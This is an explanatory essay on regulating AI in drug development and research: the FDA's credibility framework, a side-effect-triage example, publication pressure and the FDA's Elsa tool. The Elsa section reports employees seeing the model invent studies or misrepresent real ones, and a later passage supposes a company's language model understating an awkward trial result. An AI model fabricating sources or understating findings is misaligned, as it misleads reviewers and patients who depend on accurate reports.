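FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. To judge that kind of evidence, the agency proposed a method in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The method depends on the "context of use", which is the specific role and scope of a model in answering one question. It is narrower than a hospital's scope of use. "Credibility" is trust in the model's performance for that context, and the company has to earn it with evidence. The steps are:

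1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

The third step matters most because it determines how much evidence is needed. The FDA combines ratings of model influence, which is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong answer would be.

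The agency gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would be sent home. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so influence, consequence and overall risk are all high. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system uses a camera to check that each holds the right volume. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

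This is a sensible way to decide how much testing to demand, but it has a weakness that the FDA's examples don't show. A company can lower a model's rated influence by adding another source of evidence, and a human reviewer appears to count as one. Suppose the company behind Drug A has a doctor confirm each decision to send a participant home. If the doctor sees the model's answer first and nearly always agrees, the rating may fall while the danger stays the same. The measurement of Drug B's vials is a real second source because it doesn't depend on the camera's result. A regulator should ask for evidence that the doctor is similarly independent, such as how often she disagrees with the model and how often she turns out to be right.

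The guidance has no legal force, and the FDA has not finished it. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* noted that it was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025, and the drug centre's own page still calls it one. In July, Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reported that the centre also plans guidance on software assurance for AI used in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. (Anyone searching for these documents should know that the agency now writes "super intelligence" for AI, under an executive order that FDA (2026) cites.)

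European and US regulators have agreed on more general principles. The European Medicines Agency and the FDA set out ten in the two-page *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Under these principles, developers should build AI around human and ethical values, match their checks to the risk, follow existing standards and define the context of use. They should involve experts in both the AI and its medical purpose, document where data came from and what happened to it, and follow good engineering practice. The last three principles cover testing, monitoring over time and plain information for users and patients.

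Most of the principles would be hard to disagree with, and they set no numerical limits. The eighth is more demanding than it looks because it calls for assessing "the complete system including human-AI interactions", so a company that has tested only its model has not done enough. Clinicians with AI often do worse than the AI alone, so this assessment could show that a system performs worse than its model does by itself.

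In Europe, oversight of AI in drug development will have to rely mainly on guidance like this and existing medicines law. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), most uses of AI in the life of a medicine fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

### A program that sorts side-effect reports

Drug companies receive reports of possible side effects from doctors and patients for as long as a drug is on sale. In the United States they must send reports of serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days. Imagine a company that gets 10,000 reports a month, of which 1,000 describe something serious, such as a stay in hospital. It wants software to file the minor ones without anyone reading them. In tests, the software passes 2,000 reports to the safety staff and files 8,000, including ten serious ones. The first steps of the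 FDA's method might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which reports describe a minor reaction that needs no human reading? |
| Context of use | The software sorts English-language reports about one drug. It alone decides about the reports it files, and staff read the rest |
| Model influence | High, because nobody else reads the filed reports |
| Decision consequence | High, because a missed pattern delays a warning to everyone who takes the drug |
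| Evidence | Past reports that two safety doctors classified separately, with results for each type of reaction and for reports by patients |
| Human check | Staff read a random sample of filed reports and any that mention a danger sign. A named doctor can stop automatic filing |

If the software misses 10 of 1,000 serious reports in testing, its true miss rate is very likely below 2%. That is mostly reassuring if the misses are scattered at random. If a drug injured the livers of 12 patients in a year, the software would probably miss none of the 12 reports, and the safety staff would still see the pattern.

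But the software's misses may not be random. Suppose patients write that their eyes "went yellow" and the software treats this as a cosmetic complaint. It could file all 12 reports as minor, and the company would miss the pattern. Those 12 are only 0.1% of the 12,000 serious reports in a year, so the software's overall sensitivity would fall from 99% to 98.9%, and no one would notice. The company therefore has to test the software on each dangerous reaction separately, in the words patients use.

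Kandikatla and Radeljić use a similar case, non-serious events in clinical trials, as an example of a human on the loop. The software handles most cases and sends a human reviewer those with coding discrepancies, unclear seriousness or cause, or wording it can't interpret. This is a good rule for cases the software can identify as difficult, but if it misreads "yellow eyes" with high confidence, the error won't trigger a review.

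As with the cleared X-rays, a random sample would miss most individual errors. Staff who read 400 of the 8,000 filed reports have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten serious ones. Sampling works better for Drug B because a faulty filling machine usually affects many vials in the batch, whereas a rare misreading affects a handful of reports among thousands. So the company also needs a simple keyword search for danger signs, using patients' words as well as doctors'. If that brings up another 600 reports, staff would read 3,000 a month in all. At ten minutes each, this would take 500 hours, compared with about 1,670 for reading everything.

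The company does not have to show this plan to a regulator before it starts using the software. The FDA recognises that companies generally keep such safety monitoring documents themselves and show them on request, for instance during an inspection. The company remains responsible for reporting on time, whatever technology it uses. In practice, the head of drug safety must therefore be able to defend the decision to leave 8,000 reports a month mostly unread.

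### Pressure to publish

Academic researchers face no inspection of this kind, and their careers depend heavily on how much they publish. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) argues that incentives that reward speed and volume make AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour. It cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% felt adequately trained, and only 22% of US respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work, which suggests that many use it for other reasons.

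Anyone can download data from NHANES, a US health survey that combines interviews, examinations and blood tests. In *PLOS Biology*, Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted papers that used these data to link a single factor to a single disease. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. When they corrected 28 of the papers on depression for the number of tests involved, only 13 of the associations remained statistically significant. They suspected that AI and commercial "paper mills" had contributed to the increase, but they could not show how many of the papers involved either.

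If someone tests 200 factors that have nothing to do with depression, about ten will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. An AI agent can quickly run the tests and draft a paper on each of the ten. A peer reviewer who receives one of these papers sees a respected dataset and a correct calculation, but cannot know about the roughly 190 tests that found nothing.

Invented references are a cruder problem. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited several studies that did not exist. There is little excuse for this, because ordinary software can look up every reference in a database within seconds. A real paper that doesn't support the sentence that cites it is harder to catch, because somebody has to read it, and physicians have shown that they trust a wrong AI answer more when its sources look relevant.

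Funders and journals have responded with limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced in July 2025 that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher, after some had submitted more than 40 in one round. It also said it would not consider applications substantially written by AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, rules out AI as an author and asks researchers to disclose how they used it. The cap is probably the most effective of these limits because it doesn't require anyone to detect AI use, but it also forces a researcher who writes seven honest applications in a year to drop one.

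### Where the saved time goes

AI could also make research more careful by freeing up scientists' time. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 US and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research.

Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% already spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters, a good deal more time than a hurried hospital reviewer gets. AI can also do some of the checking, for example by rerunning a colleague's statistics from the raw data, which few people ever had time to do.

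The extent of this varies by field. Codreanu points out that a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist with a prediction about a protein must make the protein and test it in a living system. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

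A lab that can test five ideas is better off choosing them from fifty than from six. Picking the five that will most quickly yield a paper would be a problem, though, and the survey found a tilt toward safer questions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

These figures need some caution. Many of the survey's authors work for Google, which sells AI. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Liao and colleagues looked at behaviour instead and found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ChatGPT, more often when the request needed greater expertise. Scientists may also check answers at the bench or in a library, which chat logs wouldn't show,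 so the true share of answers they check is uncertain.

### When the regulator uses AI

The FDA's reviewers also have deadlines, as the agency aims to decide on most applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them. In 2025 it lost thousands of staff, and that June it introduced Elsa, a language model that helps employees summarise and write reports. In July, CNN reported that some employees had seen Elsa invent studies or misrepresent real ones, and had to spend time checking its answers. The commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, replied that staff didn't have to use it. CNN relied on a small number of employees and had no error rate, so its report doesn't show how often these errors occurred.

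The number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to a count cited in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). In December 2025 the agency announced plans to use AI agents to support pre-approval reviews, inspections and administrative work. By July 2026 the chief AI officer, the acting chief information officer and Makary had all left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had named as a contact for its draft guidance, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led and governed AI across the agency. The drug centre does have its own AI council, which oversees internal uses.

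An AI summary of side effects that influences an approval has a context of use, just as a company's model does. If Elsa leaves out a cluster of liver injuries and the reviewer relies on the summary, the consequence is as serious as in the case of Drug A. The FDA could apply the seven steps to its own tools and publish the results. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports a similar request from companies and academics, who want the agency to set goals, measures and a governance structure for a proposed pilot of AI in early trials.

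The FDA's draft guidance also doesn't cover AI that only helps a company write its submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. That exemption made more sense when people read the whole submission. If a company's language model understates an awkward result in a 2,000-page document, and the regulator's language model then condenses the document to five pages, the summary may omit the result even though nobody decided to hide it. A reviewer can guard against this by working directly from the trial data for the most important findings.

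### What a lab, an ethics committee or a journal can require

A principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, can ask for the analysis plan in writing before anyone gives the data to an AI. She can also require a log of every test the AI ran, including those that found nothing. Software is easier to supervise than people here, because an agent can automatically record every one of 200 tests, which a doctoral student probably wouldn't do.

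She should also name the person who vouches for the data. In *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data*, Clark, Caufield and colleagues (2026) want each project to have an ethics contact and a governance chair who certifies every data release. They also want researchers to be able to trace processed data back through each step to the unmodified source. With such a record, the team with the blank smoking fields could have found its mistake in an afternoon. Clark and colleagues go too far when they link the more than 10,000 retractions of 2023 to failures of data integrity and provenance. Most came from one publisher, Hindawi, where the problems included manipulated peer review, which better data records wouldn't have prevented.

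Labs would still be under pressure to publish. A lab that spends two of the seven hours it saves on checking will produce fewer papers than a rival that doesn't, so funders have to stop rewarding labs for publishing more. They could, for example, judge applicants on their five best papers instead of the total number.

An ethics committee can refuse a trial until the sponsor has stated what the AI will decide about participants and who can overrule it. For Drug A, the committee should ask how many people in earlier trials the model would have classified as low-risk, and how many of them had the reaction. If none of 150 did, the true risk could still be as high as 2%, which is high for a life-threatening reaction at home. The committee might then let low-risk participants leave after 12 hours, or have a nurse phone them through the night, until there are more data.

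Ethics committees seldom see studies of anonymous public data, so journals have to deal with mass-produced papers. An editor can require authors to state how many associations they tested, supply their code and confirm the result in a second dataset. Authors can lie about the number of tests, but they would find it much harder to make a chance finding reappear in data from another country. Publishers including PLOS and Frontiers tightened their rules for papers from open health datasets in 2025.
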